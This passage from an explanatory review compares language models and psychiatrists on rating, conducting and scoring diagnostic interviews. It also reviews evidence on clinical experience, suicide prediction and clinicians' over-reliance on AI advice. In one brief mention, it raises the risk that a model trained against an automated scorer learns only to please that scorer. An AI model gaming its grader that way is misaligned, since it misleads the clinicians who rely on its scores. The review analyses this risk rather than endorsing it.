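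If GPT-5.1 read a transcript of Dennis's appointment and marked his restlessness "not assessable", his psychiatrist would at least know to check for it, whereas a wrong "absent" would give no warning. But a chatbot may be less careful in conversation. The AMDP form offers "not assessable" for every symptom, and the researchers told the model to rely only on the transcript. Dennis would probably give a chatbot no such instructions. In *MentalBench*, GPT-5.1 kept two diagnoses open in only 22% of the cases that called for it.

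Because the errors differed, Lenz and colleagues simulated using GPT-5.1 as a tiebreaker. They paired clinicians who had rated the same video and found that the pairs disagreed on 35.5% of items. For those items, they added a third rating from either GPT-5.1 or a board-certified clinician.

| Interview | Random choice between the pair | Board-certified clinician decides | GPT-5.1 decides |
|---|---|---|---|
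| Depression | 42% | 63% | 69% |
| Mania | 46% | 68% | 71% |
| Schizophrenia | 41% | 59% | 52% |

The random choice is a weak comparison. Two clinicians who disagree can't both be right, so picking one at random will be right at most half the time on average. The board-certified clinicians are a stronger comparison, and GPT-5.1 slightly outperformed them except in schizophrenia, where it could not see the patient's movements or face. Each video had only three to nine board-certified clinicians, so the small differences mean little. No clinician in the study received advice from the model, so the study doesn't show whether doctors would ignore good suggestions or accept bad ones.

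One person acted all three of these patients, so transcripts of interviews with real people are a useful check. Zhu, Tashevski and colleagues had 11 openly available models read 678 partial interview transcripts from 373 people and judge whether each person was at high risk of psychosis. Bowthorpe (2026) reports in *AI could speed up psychosis assessment process, says study* that some models were about 80% accurate. But 77.7% of the participants were at high risk, so a model that always answered "high risk" would be almost as accurate. Unless the 80% figure already allows for this, it is little evidence of how well the models interpreted the interviews.

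### Conducting the whole encounter

A model that reads a transcript benefits from the good questions the psychiatrist asked. *MentalHospital* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) removed that help by using simulated patients, built from 1,193 anonymised psychiatric records from six medical centres and covering 76 disorders. About a quarter of the patients had more than one diagnosis.

Suppose one of the records were Dennis's. A language model would play him, using a list of his complaints and a description of his mental state. It would store the details of each complaint, such as how his sleep changed, as a separate memory and retrieve them only when the interviewer asked specifically about them. Each reply could also briefly describe his behaviour in brackets, such as a long pause or a flat expression. The interviewer would therefore get some of what typed conversation normally leaves out, already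 described in words.

The encounter follows the order of a real one. The interviewer questions the patient until satisfied, then requests tests, and the program returns the results of any that are in the record. The interviewer then writes a clinical note, chooses one or more of the 76 diagnoses and proposes treatment. The researchers report testing 12 models, 14 medical trainees and eight experts (five psychiatrists and three specialists in psychology), although their results list only 11 models.

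| Measure, out of 100 | Experts | Trainees | GPT-5.5 | Baichuan-M2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewing | 82.35 | 78.23 | 69.06 | 51.29 |
| Tests ordered | 91.90 | 71.05 | 22.99 | 24.76 |
| Clinical note | 88.67 | 82.91 | 45.44 | 50.54 |
| Broad category of disorder | 90.59 | 81.42 | 70.23 | 80.56 |
| Exact disorder | 83.24 | 72.58 | 49.85 | 43.19 |
| Average | 87.35 | 77.24 | 51.51 | 50.07 |

The first three measures show how much of the information in the patient's record the interviewer recovered. Yang and colleagues report that the strongest model trails experts by 37.28 points, but that figure is for Baichuan-M2, a Chinese model built for medicine. GPT-5.5 has a slightly higher average and trails experts by 35.84 points.

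Much of this gap comes from requests for medical tests, where the comparison is hard to trust. An interviewer scores well by requesting the tests in the patient's record, whether or not the patient needed them. The paper's sample record, for a 24-year-old with schizophrenia, lists blood and urine tests, a chest X-ray, an electrocardiogram and a recording of brain activity, none clearly abnormal. If a hospital runs all these tests at every admission, requesting a chest X-ray raises the score. Doctors used to such routines would think of it, but the researchers had told the models to request only tests that were genuinely necessary. The interface for human users also displays the available tests, which gave a large advantage to any experts who used it, because the models had to name the tests unprompted.

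Leaving out the tests narrows the gap, but GPT-5.5 still trails the experts by 27.57 points and the trainees by about 20. That is larger than any clinician gap in the comparisons between specialties.

The score for the exact disorder needs care too. It is a ranking measure, so 49.85 does not mean that GPT-5.5 was right half the time. For a patient with one diagnosis, the formula reduces to:

score = 1 / log₂(position of the correct diagnosis + 1)

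A correct diagnosis scores 1 if the model lists it first, 0.63 if second and 0.5 if third. If Dennis had bipolar disorder, a model that listed depression, an anxiety disorder and then bipolar disorder would score 0.5. A model could average 0.5 by always listing the right diagnosis third, or by listing it first for half the patients and omitting it for the rest. Either result would be bad for a patient about to start an antidepressant.

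In the interview itself, GPT-5.5 scored 13 points below the experts and 9 below the trainees. Other general-purpose models did far worse, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 drawing out 30% of the facts in the records and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 31%. This fits MedRealMM's finding that doctors did better than every model when the next step was to take a history.

The models were weakest on mental state. GPT-5.5 drew out 85% of the facts about patients' complaints but only 56% of those about their mental state, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro drew out 42% and 23%. Yang and colleagues conclude that models fail to recognise how important the mental status examination is. They may be right, but the breakdown covers five models and no clinicians, so facts about mental state may be harder for clinicians to draw out too.

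GPT-5.5's notes covered 66% of the facts about mental state, more than its interviews had drawn out. This may be because the two figures come from different scoring methods, or because the model wrote standard phrases such as "alert and oriented" without having checked. The score for notes counts every fact that matches the record, including lucky guesses. A psychiatrist who later relied on such a note could wrongly believe that someone had tested Dennis's concentration.

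### Empathy and treatment ratings

On *MentalHospital*'s quality ratings, every model scored higher than the experts for empathy, and most scored higher for treatment.

| Rating, 1 to 5 | Experts | Trainees | GPT-5.5 | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 1.22 | 1.63 | 1.50 | 2.16 |
| Professional interviewing | 4.25 | 3.86 | 3.63 | 3.72 |
| Appropriate treatment | 2.96 | 2.47 | 3.48 | 3.48 |

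The empathy scores are so low that a model needed little to beat the experts. The top scorer, Google's small MedGemma 4B, drew out only a quarter of the facts in the records. In one of the paper's examples, a patient mentions feeling anxious and sometimes hearing strange sounds. GPT-5.5 asked whether the sounds were like whispering in the ear or came from outside. Qwen3-14B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, said how frightening that must be and asked to hear more. GPT-5.5 recovered 90% of the relevant facts and got 1 out of 5 for empathy, while Qwen3-14B recovered 7.5% and got 4. Dennis might prefer Qwen3-14B, but he would be safer with GPT-5.5, since hearing voices can change both the diagnosis and how urgent the case is.

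These ratings of the encounters came from small language models, which Yang and colleagues trained on other models' gradings and then on clinicians' choices among those gradings. The small models matched the experts' exact score 79% of the time, but the test included only responses on which three experts had all agreed. They may do less well on responses that divide psychiatrists.

The treatment ratings also favour thorough writing. To get full marks, a plan must cover what to do if the first treatment fails or the patient's condition changes. A model can write this in seconds, but a busy psychiatrist may not bother to write it down for a simulated patient. GPT-5.5's high treatment rating also seems inconsistent with its trouble naming the disorder. The grader considers whether the plan suits the stated diagnosis as well as the case, so a careful plan for depression might score well even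 if Dennis had bipolar disorder.

### Asking the right questions

GPT-5.1 rated finished interviews as well as the average junior clinician, but GPT-5.5, a newer model, did worse than trainees when it had to conduct the interview. The studies differ in their patients, scoring and clinicians, so their results cannot be compared directly. Still, the results make sense because rating an interview and conducting one are different skills. Once a psychiatrist has asked Dennis about periods of unusual energy and he has described his good fortnight, a model only has to interpret his answer. A model conducting the interview has to raise the subject itself, detect when he brushes the question off, and try again.

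Poor questioning probably explains only part of GPT-5.5's difficulty with diagnosis in *MentalHospital*. In *PsychiatryBench*, GPT-5 named exactly the right set of disorders in only 45% of textbook cases, even though it was given all the facts. Exchanging interview transcripts would help separate problems of questioning from problems of reasoning. GPT-5.5 could diagnose patients from the experts' interviews to test its reasoning, and the experts could diagnose the same patients from GPT-5.5's interviews to test its questions.

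A final diagnosis may not show how a model reached it. In *DIPSY* (2026), models had up to 20 turns to question simulated psychiatric patients, and models with similar diagnostic accuracy interviewed quite differently. Qwen3 235B tended to settle on a diagnosis early, with less supporting evidence. Claude Sonnet 5 kept a short, selective list of possible diagnoses. Google's Gemini was good at following up a suspicion with a targeted question. Two models might both diagnose Dennis with depression, one after asking about high energy and the other without having considered it, and a test that checks only the diagnosis would score them the same. A weakness of *DIPSY* is that the same model played the patient and judged the interview.

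Fewer studies have tested AI interviews with real people. In *Generative AI-assisted clinical interviewing of mental health*, an AI system interviewed people using the DSM-5 criteria, and researchers compared its assessments with the diagnoses participants said clinicians had given them. The AI assessments agreed with those diagnoses better than standard rating scales did for depression, bipolar disorder, obsessive-compulsive disorder and autism. There was no significant difference for five other conditions, including PTSD and generalised anxiety disorder.

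This is encouraging for anyone who would otherwise fill in a questionnaire, but it does not show that the AI interviews as well as a clinician. People who already have a diagnosis have often learned which of their experiences count as symptoms, and may describe them in clinical terms. Dennis is a harder case because nobody has told him that his good fortnight might matter.

Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026), in *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses*, divided interviewing and diagnosis between two AI agents. One conducts the interview, using a notepad, written guidance from experts and reference tools for ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. The other reads the transcript and ranks the possible diagnoses, listing the evidence for and against each one and what is missing. In tests with four models and 53 development cases, the two-agent system's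 diagnoses matched the reference diagnoses more often than those produced by simply prompting a model.

The researchers then ran 101 interviews with human participants. Two psychologists, who did not see the system's reports, judged the quality of each interview and which diagnoses the transcript supported. This is a fairer way to judge an interviewer than comparing its diagnosis with a record, because it separates what the person said from how the system interpreted it. The list of missing evidence could also help a clinician reviewing the report decide what to ask. For Dennis, it might include "no information about past periods of high energy" under bipolar disorder.

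### Training a model to interview

Google DeepMind tried to improve the interviewer itself. Schmidgall and colleagues started with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a lightweight model, and used reinforcement learning, in which a model acts, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high one. The training had four steps:

1. A program invents a patient. It draws a diagnosis according to how common each disorder is, adds an age, a personality and a way of talking, and has a language model write the full case, including the correct diagnosis and treatment. This produced 48,243 psychiatric cases.
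2. The model in training interviews the patient, whom another language model plays. The patient's mood and honesty can change at every turn. A clumsy question may make the patient hold back, and the most important facts come out only after some rapport and the right question.
3. The model submits a ranked list of diagnoses and a plan. A larger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then scores the whole encounter.
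4. The model interviews the same patient several times. Training strengthens the choices it made in the interviews that scored above the group's average and weakens those it made in the others.

The score in step 3 combines clinical quality with penalties for mistakes:

reward = 3 × clinical score − worst clinical error − worst safety failure − procedural penalties

The clinical score runs from 0 to 1, and the researchers limit the reward to between −6 and 3. Suppose the model interviews Dennis well enough for a clinical score of 0.7, which adds 2.1 to the reward. If it never asks about high energy and the scorer counts this as a missed critical question, it loses 1.5 and ends with 0.6. If it also recommends a drug that is dangerous with one he already takes, it loses another 3 and ends with −2.4. A friendly manner cannot make up for that loss. The model also loses points for long interviews,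 with the penalty starting at 30 turns and reaching one point at 40.

Only the worst failure in each group counts. Missing a critical question and under-triage (judging a case less urgent than it is) belong to the same group, and each carries a penalty of 1.5. A model that misses a critical question therefore receives no further penalty for under-triage, although its clinical score should still be lower.

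Clinicians designed the structure of the 48,243 cases but did not check the diagnoses and treatments in each one. The model was therefore trained partly on another model's output, and it might have learned only how to get high scores from the scorer. The interviews in which psychiatrists played the patients tested for this. An independent psychiatrist scored each transcript, and the trained model got the higher total in 46 of the 60 pairs (76.7%).

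| Measure | Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical skills, 1 to 5 | Psychiatrists as patients | 2.32 | 3.04 |
| Appropriate list of possible diagnoses | Psychiatrists as patients | 33.3% | 68.3% |
| Comprehensive and appropriate treatment | Psychiatrists as patients | 26.7% | 46.7% |
| At least one inappropriate treatment | Psychiatrists as patients | 20.0% | 11.7% |
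| At least one critical question missed | Simulated patients | 96.9% | 60.6% |
| Under-triage | Adversarial simulated patients | 30.5% | 12.9% |

The clinical skills that improved most were asking about past medical history and reviewing physical symptoms. Scores for both rose by more than a point on the five-point scale. Dennis would be more likely to be asked about his thyroid, his medicines and his family. The difference in fostering a relationship with the patient was small enough to be due to chance.

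Treatment improved less, and more than half the encounters still ended without a comprehensive and appropriate recommendation. Schmidgall and colleagues suggest that treatment depends more on medical knowledge, which a model doesn't gain by practising interviews, and that a lightweight model has less of it. They also note that the choice of psychiatric treatment is more subjective, so some defensible plans may have received lower scores. The fall in inappropriate treatments could be due to chance.

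The 60.6% failure rate sounds worse than it is, because an interview counts as a failure if the model misses even one item on a list of critical topics. If the list had ten topics and the model covered each one 91% of the time, independently of the others, it would still miss at least one topic in 61% of interviews. Under the same assumptions, the untrained model would have covered each topic about 71% of the time. Whether an omission does harm depends on the topic, and for Dennis the most important one is a past period of high energy.

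A score of 3 for clinical skills means "satisfactory" and 4 means "favourable", so psychiatrists considered the trained model's interviews just about acceptable on average. The study shows that training can correct some of the weakness in interviewing, but it compared the trained model only with its untrained version. No psychiatrist, nurse or trainee interviewed the same patients, and neither did a larger model such as GPT-5.5. The study therefore can't show how much training narrows the gap between the model and clinicians.

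Simulated patients also made the training look more effective than it was. When they replaced the psychiatrists in the same 60 scenarios, with the same automated scorer, the untrained model's score rose by 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the trained model's by 0.23. The trained model, which had practised on this simulator, finished after a median of 16 turns there, compared with 60 with psychiatrists. The gains from training in each scenario were only weakly correlated between the two settings (0.14, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none). Schmidgall and colleagues conclude that simulation can show which model is better but not by how much.

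*MentalHospital* may not show the exact size of the gap between clinicians and models, because every patient was simulated. The clinicians faced the same kind of patients as the models, but an experienced psychiatrist may be better at drawing out a nervous person than at getting a program to release its next memory. If so, the gap would be wider with real patients. When psychiatrists play the patients instead, they may present symptoms more neatly than someone who is ill.

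The adversarial test used 256 simulated patients designed to provoke dangerous mistakes. Some hid a crisis behind a harmless complaint, while others invented symptoms, pressed for an unsafe prescription or refused the care they needed. Training cut under-triage cases from 78 to 33. Missed warning signs fell from 10.9% to 6.2%, and unsafe treatment recommendations fell from 6.2% to 0.8%.

These rates don't predict how often the model would fail with ordinary patients, who are mostly not trying to mislead it. But they may understate how often it fails in an emergency, because the 12.9% is a share of all 256 scenarios, and only a patient in a life-threatening crisis can count as under-triaged. If half the scenarios involved such a crisis, the trained model missed about a quarter of those crises.

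Most of the remaining failures involved careful concealment, such as a patient who mentioned access to a lethal means of suicide in the middle of a routine medical story. For example, a patient might come in about back pain and mention in passing that he has months of painkillers saved up at home. If the model then just asked where it hurts, a filter that checks its replies would miss the mistake because the reply itself contains nothing harmful.

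## Whether clinical experience improves judgement

A language model can learn from written accounts of far more patients than any psychiatrist will meet, but many clinicians would say that years of practice teach them things that texts do not. A psychiatrist who has treated many professional drivers may suspect early on that Dennis, who drives for a living, is understating his drinking to protect his job. If he mentions that he once repainted his whole house in a fortnight, an experienced psychiatrist might suspect a manic episode that a trainee might miss. With experience, a psychiatrist may also learn to leave a diagnosis open, and to see Dennis again next week if there is no pressing reason to prescribe today.

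If practice improves judgement in these ways, more experienced clinicians should be right more often, and their patients should do better. Researchers have tested both predictions for decades.

### Experience and accuracy

Spengler, White and colleagues (2009), in *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project*, pooled 75 studies that compared 4,607 clinicians' experience with the accuracy of their judgements, such as diagnoses, prognoses and treatment choices. More experienced clinicians were more accurate by a d of 0.12. A follow-up covering research from 1997 to 2010 included 6,685 clinicians and found a d of 0.16, with a confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.26. If accuracy follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, d converts into a probability:

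chance that the more experienced of two clinicians is the more accurate = Φ(d / √2)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If Dennis chose the more experienced of two clinicians, he would pick the more accurate one about 53% of the time at a d of 0.12 and about 54.5% of the time at a d of 0.16, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

Spengler and colleagues describe the effect as almost a 13% increase in accuracy, which sounds larger than a d of 0.12. The figure matches the result of a common method for presenting small effects, which converts a d of 0.12 into success rates of 47% for less experienced clinicians and 53% for more experienced ones. The second rate is 13% higher than the first in relative terms, but only 6 percentage points higher.

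The average may obscure a large gain early in a clinician's career. "Experience" in these studies included education as well as practice, and many of them compared people who already had some of both. One of the largest effects in the 2009 review (d = 1.71) came from comparing people with no clinical experience to people with a lot. With an effect that large, an experienced person would be more accurate than an inexperienced one 89% of the time. Clinicians may therefore learn a great deal in their first few years and little afterwards. Experts' ten-point lead over trainees in *MentalHospital* would fit this, though the experts also had more formal training.

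Unreliable reference standards also make the effect look smaller, just as they shrink the measured gap between models and clinicians.

Research on doctors in general is less favourable to experience. *Systematic review: the relationship between clinical experience and quality of health care* (2005) covers 62 evaluations of how doctors' knowledge or quality of care changes with age or years since graduation. Performance fell with time on every measure in 32 of them and rose on every measure in only one. Some of this decline is probably due to out-of-date training, since guidelines have changed since older doctors graduated. A model trained on recent texts may have the same advantage as a recent graduate, but that is little evidence about whether experience helps someone notice that a patient's story doesn't make sense.

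Knowing when to wait also depends on knowing when you might be wrong. *A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making* (Miller, Spengler and Spengler, 2015) combined 36 studies of 1,485 clinicians and found a correlation of only 0.15 between confidence and accuracy. If both follow bell curves, the more confident of two judgements would be the more accurate about 55% of the time. The correlation is higher than the field had assumed, but confidence is still a weak guide for a psychiatrist deciding whether to treat Dennis today. Hanss and colleagues found a similar weakness in language models when they asked three OpenAI models to rate their own chances of being right.

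### Therapists' results over time

The second prediction is that patients do better as their clinicians gain experience. *Do Psychotherapists Improve With Time and Experience?* (Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues, 2016) tested this with 170 therapists at an American university's counselling centre. Their 6,591 patients completed a 45-item questionnaire about symptoms, relationships and daily life before each session. The researchers had almost five years of results for the average therapist and nearly 18 years for the longest-serving. They compared therapists with their own earlier results because older and younger therapists differ in more than experience. The centre assigned most patients to whichever therapist had a free slot, so the most experienced therapists did not automatically get the hardest cases.

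Patients improved during therapy by an average effect size (d) of 0.94. This improvement shrank by 0.012 for each extra year of a therapist's experience. The researchers estimated that this meant one fewer successful outcome a year for every 148 patients. Over ten years the decline would be 0.12, which is small, but most people would expect results to get better with experience. The decline remained when the researchers allowed for how ill patients were at the start, the number of sessions, and therapists' age and caseload size.

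Some therapists may have improved. When the researchers fitted a separate trend line for each therapist, 39% of the lines sloped upwards. But half the therapists in the study had 19 patients or fewer, and with so few, a line can slope upwards by chance. The researchers' main model, which allows for this, estimates an average yearly change of −0.012, with a standard deviation of about 0.017 between therapists. If those changes follow a bell curve, about 24% of therapists really improved.

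But the odds that a patient left after one or two sessions fell by about 2% for each year of a therapist's experience, or about 17% over ten years. This matters for someone like Dennis, who might not come back after a bad first appointment. Keeping more patients could also have made experienced therapists' results look worse, because patients who would otherwise have left stayed long enough to be counted. The decline in results persisted when the researchers allowed for changes in early departures, so retention probably doesn't explain it.

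Goldberg and colleagues cite a survey of more than 4,000 therapists in which most felt they had kept developing throughout their careers, along with research showing that therapists overestimate their results and often miss patients who are getting worse.

In *Does practice really make perfect?*, Germer, Weyrich and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis with 241 therapists and 3,432 patients at a German university clinic. Experience was largely unrelated to how much patients improved, whether they recovered or whether they left early. There was some sign that experienced therapists reached the same results in fewer sessions. If that holds up, experience could shorten waiting lists even if it doesn't improve recovery.

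Both studies looked at talking therapy, and most of the American patients were students. If psychiatrists recognised bipolar disorder sooner after twenty years in practice, neither study would have detected it.

### Clinicians against statistical formulas

Other studies compare clinicians with statistical formulas. A formula predicts an outcome by adding up facts such as age, earlier admissions and test scores, each with a fixed weight. A clinician may have the same facts but decides case by case how much each one matters. A meta-analysis of 67 studies, from a search covering 56 years of research, found that formulas were somewhat more accurate than mental health practitioners, with a 13% advantage in the most rigorous studies. If the researchers calculated this figure in the same way as Spengler and colleagues calculated theirs, formulas outperform clinicians by about as much as experienced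 clinicians outperform less experienced ones.

The result varied with the type of prediction and the information available, and formulas were not always more accurate than clinicians. A review of diagnostic rules across medicine found that they were rarely better than doctors' judgement. In a follow-up study of adults referred to psychiatry by hospitals after self-harm, most risk scales predicted repeat self-harm no better than clinicians or the patients themselves, and some did considerably worse.

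A formula gives the same result whenever it receives the same facts, and researchers can check its predictions against what happened to thousands of people. A language model's reply can change with the wording of the question, so a formula's success does not show that chatbots would also succeed.

### Predicting suicide

A psychiatrist's judgement seems to matter most in assessing suicide risk, but clinicians predict it poorly. *Accuracy of Clinician Predictions of Future Self-Harm* (Woodford, Spittal and colleagues) pooled eight evaluations with 22,499 predictions about patients in emergency departments or psychiatric hospitals. Clinicians had rated only 31% of the patients who later harmed themselves as high risk. Of the patients they rated high risk, 22% later harmed themselves, compared with 11% of those they rated low risk and about 15% of all patients.

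Successful treatment could make a correct prediction look wrong. If a psychiatrist rates a patient as high risk and arranges good care, the patient may never self-harm. Woodford and colleagues concluded that this could not explain the predictions' poor accuracy. In the trials they cite, the most effective therapy cut repeated self-harm by about 10 percentage points, and many patients don't attend the care they are offered. Even with all 10 points added to the observed rate, only about a third of the high-risk patients would have harmed themselves.

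The main obstacle is that the outcome is uncommon. The share of high-risk ratings that prove correct depends on prevalence as well as skill:

share correct = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome whom the clinician rates high risk, and specificity is the share of everyone else whom the clinician rates low risk. A psychiatrist with 90% for both would be far better than any in these studies. About 1% of patients die by suicide in the year after hospital treatment for self-harm. Among 1,000 such patients, this psychiatrist would rate 9 of the 10 who will die as high risk, but also 99 of the others, so only about 8% of the high-risk ratings would be correct. Neither more experience nor a better language model could remove this limit, because so few of these patients die by suicide.

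*Prediction of Suicide Attempts Using Clinician Assessment* (Nock, Millner and colleagues, 2022) compared clinicians with other sources of information about the same 1,818 patients, who had come to a Boston emergency department with psychiatric problems. Before each patient left, the clinician estimated the chance of a suicide attempt, and the patient completed a tablet questionnaire that took about 25 minutes. The researchers measured accuracy as the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a patient who later attempted suicide had a higher predicted risk than one who did not.

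| Source of the prediction | AUC at 1 month | AUC at 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician's assessment | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Health records | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Patient's questionnaire | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Questionnaire and clinician's assessment | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The clinician's assessment added almost nothing once the researchers had the questionnaire. But the comparison put the clinicians at a disadvantage in two ways. They had to estimate what would happen without treatment, while the outcome reflected whatever treatment the patient received. The study also excluded people with florid psychosis or acute intoxication because they could not give consent, and a clinician may learn more about such patients by watching than by asking.

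*Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models* (Corke, Mullin and colleagues, 2021) combined 102 sets of predictions of death by suicide. When clinicians judged the risk, the odds of suicide were 4.7 times as high in the higher-risk group as in the lower-risk group (confidence interval 2.1 to 10.9). With machine learning, they were 11.6 times as high (6.0 to 22.3), but the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant. The review also used only results from the data on which researchers had built the models, and models usually perform better on that data than they do with new patients. In the studies that followed patients over time, only 2.8% of people in the high-risk groups died by suicide.

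These studies measure how well clinicians predict, but they don't compare senior clinicians with junior ones. They do show that a psychiatrist's sense of which patients are in danger is weak evidence that experience supplies what a model lacks.

### What these studies may miss

Years are a crude measure of experience. Two psychiatrists may each have worked for twenty years, one doing short medication reviews and the other assessing emergencies, and a study that counts only years would rate them as equally experienced. Goldberg and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only the quantity of therapists' experience.

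Clinicians differ in ability, even if years of experience don't explain it. In a review of 20 studies, with 3,743 therapists and 123,039 patients, therapists accounted for 5% of the variation in patients' outcomes. This implies a standard deviation between therapists of about 0.22 (the square root of 0.05). Patients of a therapist one standard deviation above average would therefore end up better off than patients of a therapist one below, by a d of about 0.45. This is close to the effect of ChatMind compared with no intervention in the trial by Kuta and colleagues. In Goldberg and colleagues' study, therapists explained only about 1% of the variation, which would reduce the difference to 0.2.

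Learning also needs prompt and specific feedback, which psychiatrists seldom get. A surgeon whose stitches fail usually finds out within days. But suppose a psychiatrist starts a patient on an antidepressant and the patient becomes manic four months later. If another hospital treats the mania, the psychiatrist may never hear about it, and could make the same mistake with the next patient.

Feedback alone may not be enough, because the therapists at the counselling centre could see their patients' scores at any time and still did not improve on average. *The Question of Expertise in Psychotherapy* (Miller, Hubble and Chow, 2018) argues that clinicians need deliberate practice, which means working on a particular weakness with a coach, immediate feedback and repeated attempts. In one exercise, therapists watched a video of an angry client and responded as if they were in the room. Thinking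 over their own responses did not help, but they became warmer and more collaborative when they received specific feedback and tried again. At one agency that regularly measured outcomes and combined this with feedback and deliberate practice, therapists improved every year for seven years.

The evidence for deliberate practice is still limited. Chow, Miller and colleagues (2015), in *The role of deliberate practice*, found that time spent improving skills predicted clients' outcomes while years of experience did not, but this part of their study had only 17 therapists. The therapists who practise most may also be more talented or motivated to begin with. Miller, Hubble and Chow acknowledge that the findings need to be tested in randomised trials.

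Experience may matter most in emergencies that are too rare to change average accuracy much. Suppose two in every 100 judgements concern an emergency such as psychosis after childbirth. Experienced and inexperienced clinicians are both right 70% of the time in routine cases, but in emergencies the experienced ones are right 90% of the time and the inexperienced ones 50%. Their overall accuracy would be 70.4% and 69.6%, a difference that most studies would miss. The counselling centre's patients, whose average age was under 23, would have given therapists few chances to show such a skill. This lack of evidence also means that nobody has shown that experienced clinicians are better at judging rare emergencies.

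A psychiatrist can predict poorly and still give good care. One who cannot tell whether Dennis will harm himself can still treat his depression, help him to drink less, ask his family to support him and agree with him on what he will do if his thoughts get worse. Woodford and colleagues recommend roughly this approach, with care based on patients' needs and the risks that can be changed rather than on whether patients are classed as high or low risk. Britain's guidelines also advise against using risk scales to decide who gets care after self-harm. Experience might make a psychiatrist better at providing this kind of help even if it doesn't make predictions more accurate.

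### Catching errors in AI advice

A clinician who reviews a model's advice needs to notice when it is wrong. No study appears to have tested whether experienced psychiatrists are better than inexperienced ones at catching errors in psychiatric advice from a real language model. The rating study by Lenz and colleagues could not answer this because most of its clinicians were early in their careers and none of them saw the model's ratings. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, a 2026 review, takes its main example of automation bias (trusting a system's suggestion over contrary evidence) from physicians' diagnoses rather than mental health care.

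The closest test, *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist* (Maslej, Kloiber and colleagues, 2023), used simulated advice. The researchers showed 83 Canadian psychiatrists and residents the notes from four visits by an invented patient with depression. Each note came with a summary and a treatment recommendation, attributed either to AI or to the patient's psychiatrist. Some were deliberately wrong. At the second visit, for example, the patient was improving on her medicine, but the recommendation was to lower the dose. Participants rated the summaries and recommendations from 1 to 5, and a larger gap between their ratings of correct and incorrect advice means they were better at telling the two apart.

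| Years in practice | Participants | Gap for summaries | Gap for recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 49 | 0.81 | 1.52 |
| 6–10 | 11 | 0.53 | 1.53 |
| 11–20 | 8 | 0.20 | 2.11 |
| More than 20 | 13 | 0.52 | 1.64 |

The group with 11 to 20 years in practice was the worst at distinguishing summaries and the best at distinguishing recommendations, but it had only eight people, so both results may well be due to chance. Maslej and colleagues found little evidence that years in practice made a difference, but the senior groups were too small to rule out a difference. Participants rated correct recommendations lower when they believed the source was AI (3.13) than when they believed it was a psychiatrist (3.61), so some might reject good advice from a model.

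In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues asked 220 American prescribers, 89% of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Five experts had scored each drug as 0 for a poor choice, 0.5 for a fair one and 1 for the best. Prescribers averaged 0.357 without advice and 0.299 when a simulated AI tool gave a wrong recommendation, even though they rated wrong recommendations as less helpful than right ones. Right recommendations did not significantly improve their choices. The researchers adjusted for years of experience but did not report its effect. The typical participant had prescribed antidepressants for ten years and still scored below "fair" without advice, so either experience had taught them little about these choices or the experts' preferences were narrower than ordinary good practice.

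In radiology, experience seems to protect against bad advice. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from AI.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
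| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups did about equally well when the suggestions were right. Experience helped when the suggestions were wrong, but even the very experienced radiologists then got more ratings wrong than right. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a similar pattern among 20 radiology residents who read written breast-imaging cases. Residents at the higher level of training had about 91% lower odds of being swayed by AI, but the sample was small.

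These results suggest why *PsychBench* (2025) can't settle whether experience improves judgement in psychiatry. Help from a language model raised junior psychiatrists' scores for choosing medicines by 14%, while more experienced psychiatrists gained almost nothing. With that help, psychiatrists with intermediate experience took 217 seconds per case instead of 337. Senior psychiatrists may have had little to learn from the advice, or may have paid less attention to it. Either way, the test doesn't show whether they would have caught a serious mistake.

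The way a model presents its advice may matter as much as who reads it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), a study outside psychiatry, physicians first answered questions alone and then saw a model's answer. When they had been right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer 92% of the time if the model cited no source, but 35% if it cited one.

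An AI system's errors may also be harder to catch in psychiatry than in radiology. A radiologist who doubts a suggestion can look at the mammogram again. If a chatbot interviews a patient and fails to ask an important question, a psychiatrist won't find the answer in its summary and would have to talk to the patient again.

### Experience and what comes with it

People who say they would rather have an experienced psychiatrist than a chatbot may be thinking of advantages that don't depend on experience. A psychiatrist who qualified last month can smell alcohol on a patient, examine him, order a blood test, prescribe a medicine and arrange a hospital bed, and so can a colleague with thirty years in practice. A chatbot could not do any of this unless someone gave it the means, even if it were as accurate as either of them.

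Knowing a patient over time is different from having clinical experience. A new psychiatrist who has seen a patient every month for a year may notice that he is speaking faster than usual, while a professor meeting him for the first time would not know how he usually speaks. A chatbot that kept records of its conversations with him could have some of this advantage, at least in noticing changes in how he writes.

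Training is harder to separate from experience, because clinicians usually gain both together. Miller, Hubble and Chow argue that even formal training does little to improve the results of talking therapy. They cite research in which qualified therapists did no better than students, and a five-year study in which supervision made no significant difference to clients' outcomes. Their argument doesn't extend to medical decisions. A student may listen to Dennis as well as a professor does, but without medical training would not know which physical illnesses can look like depression or how to prescribe lithium safely.

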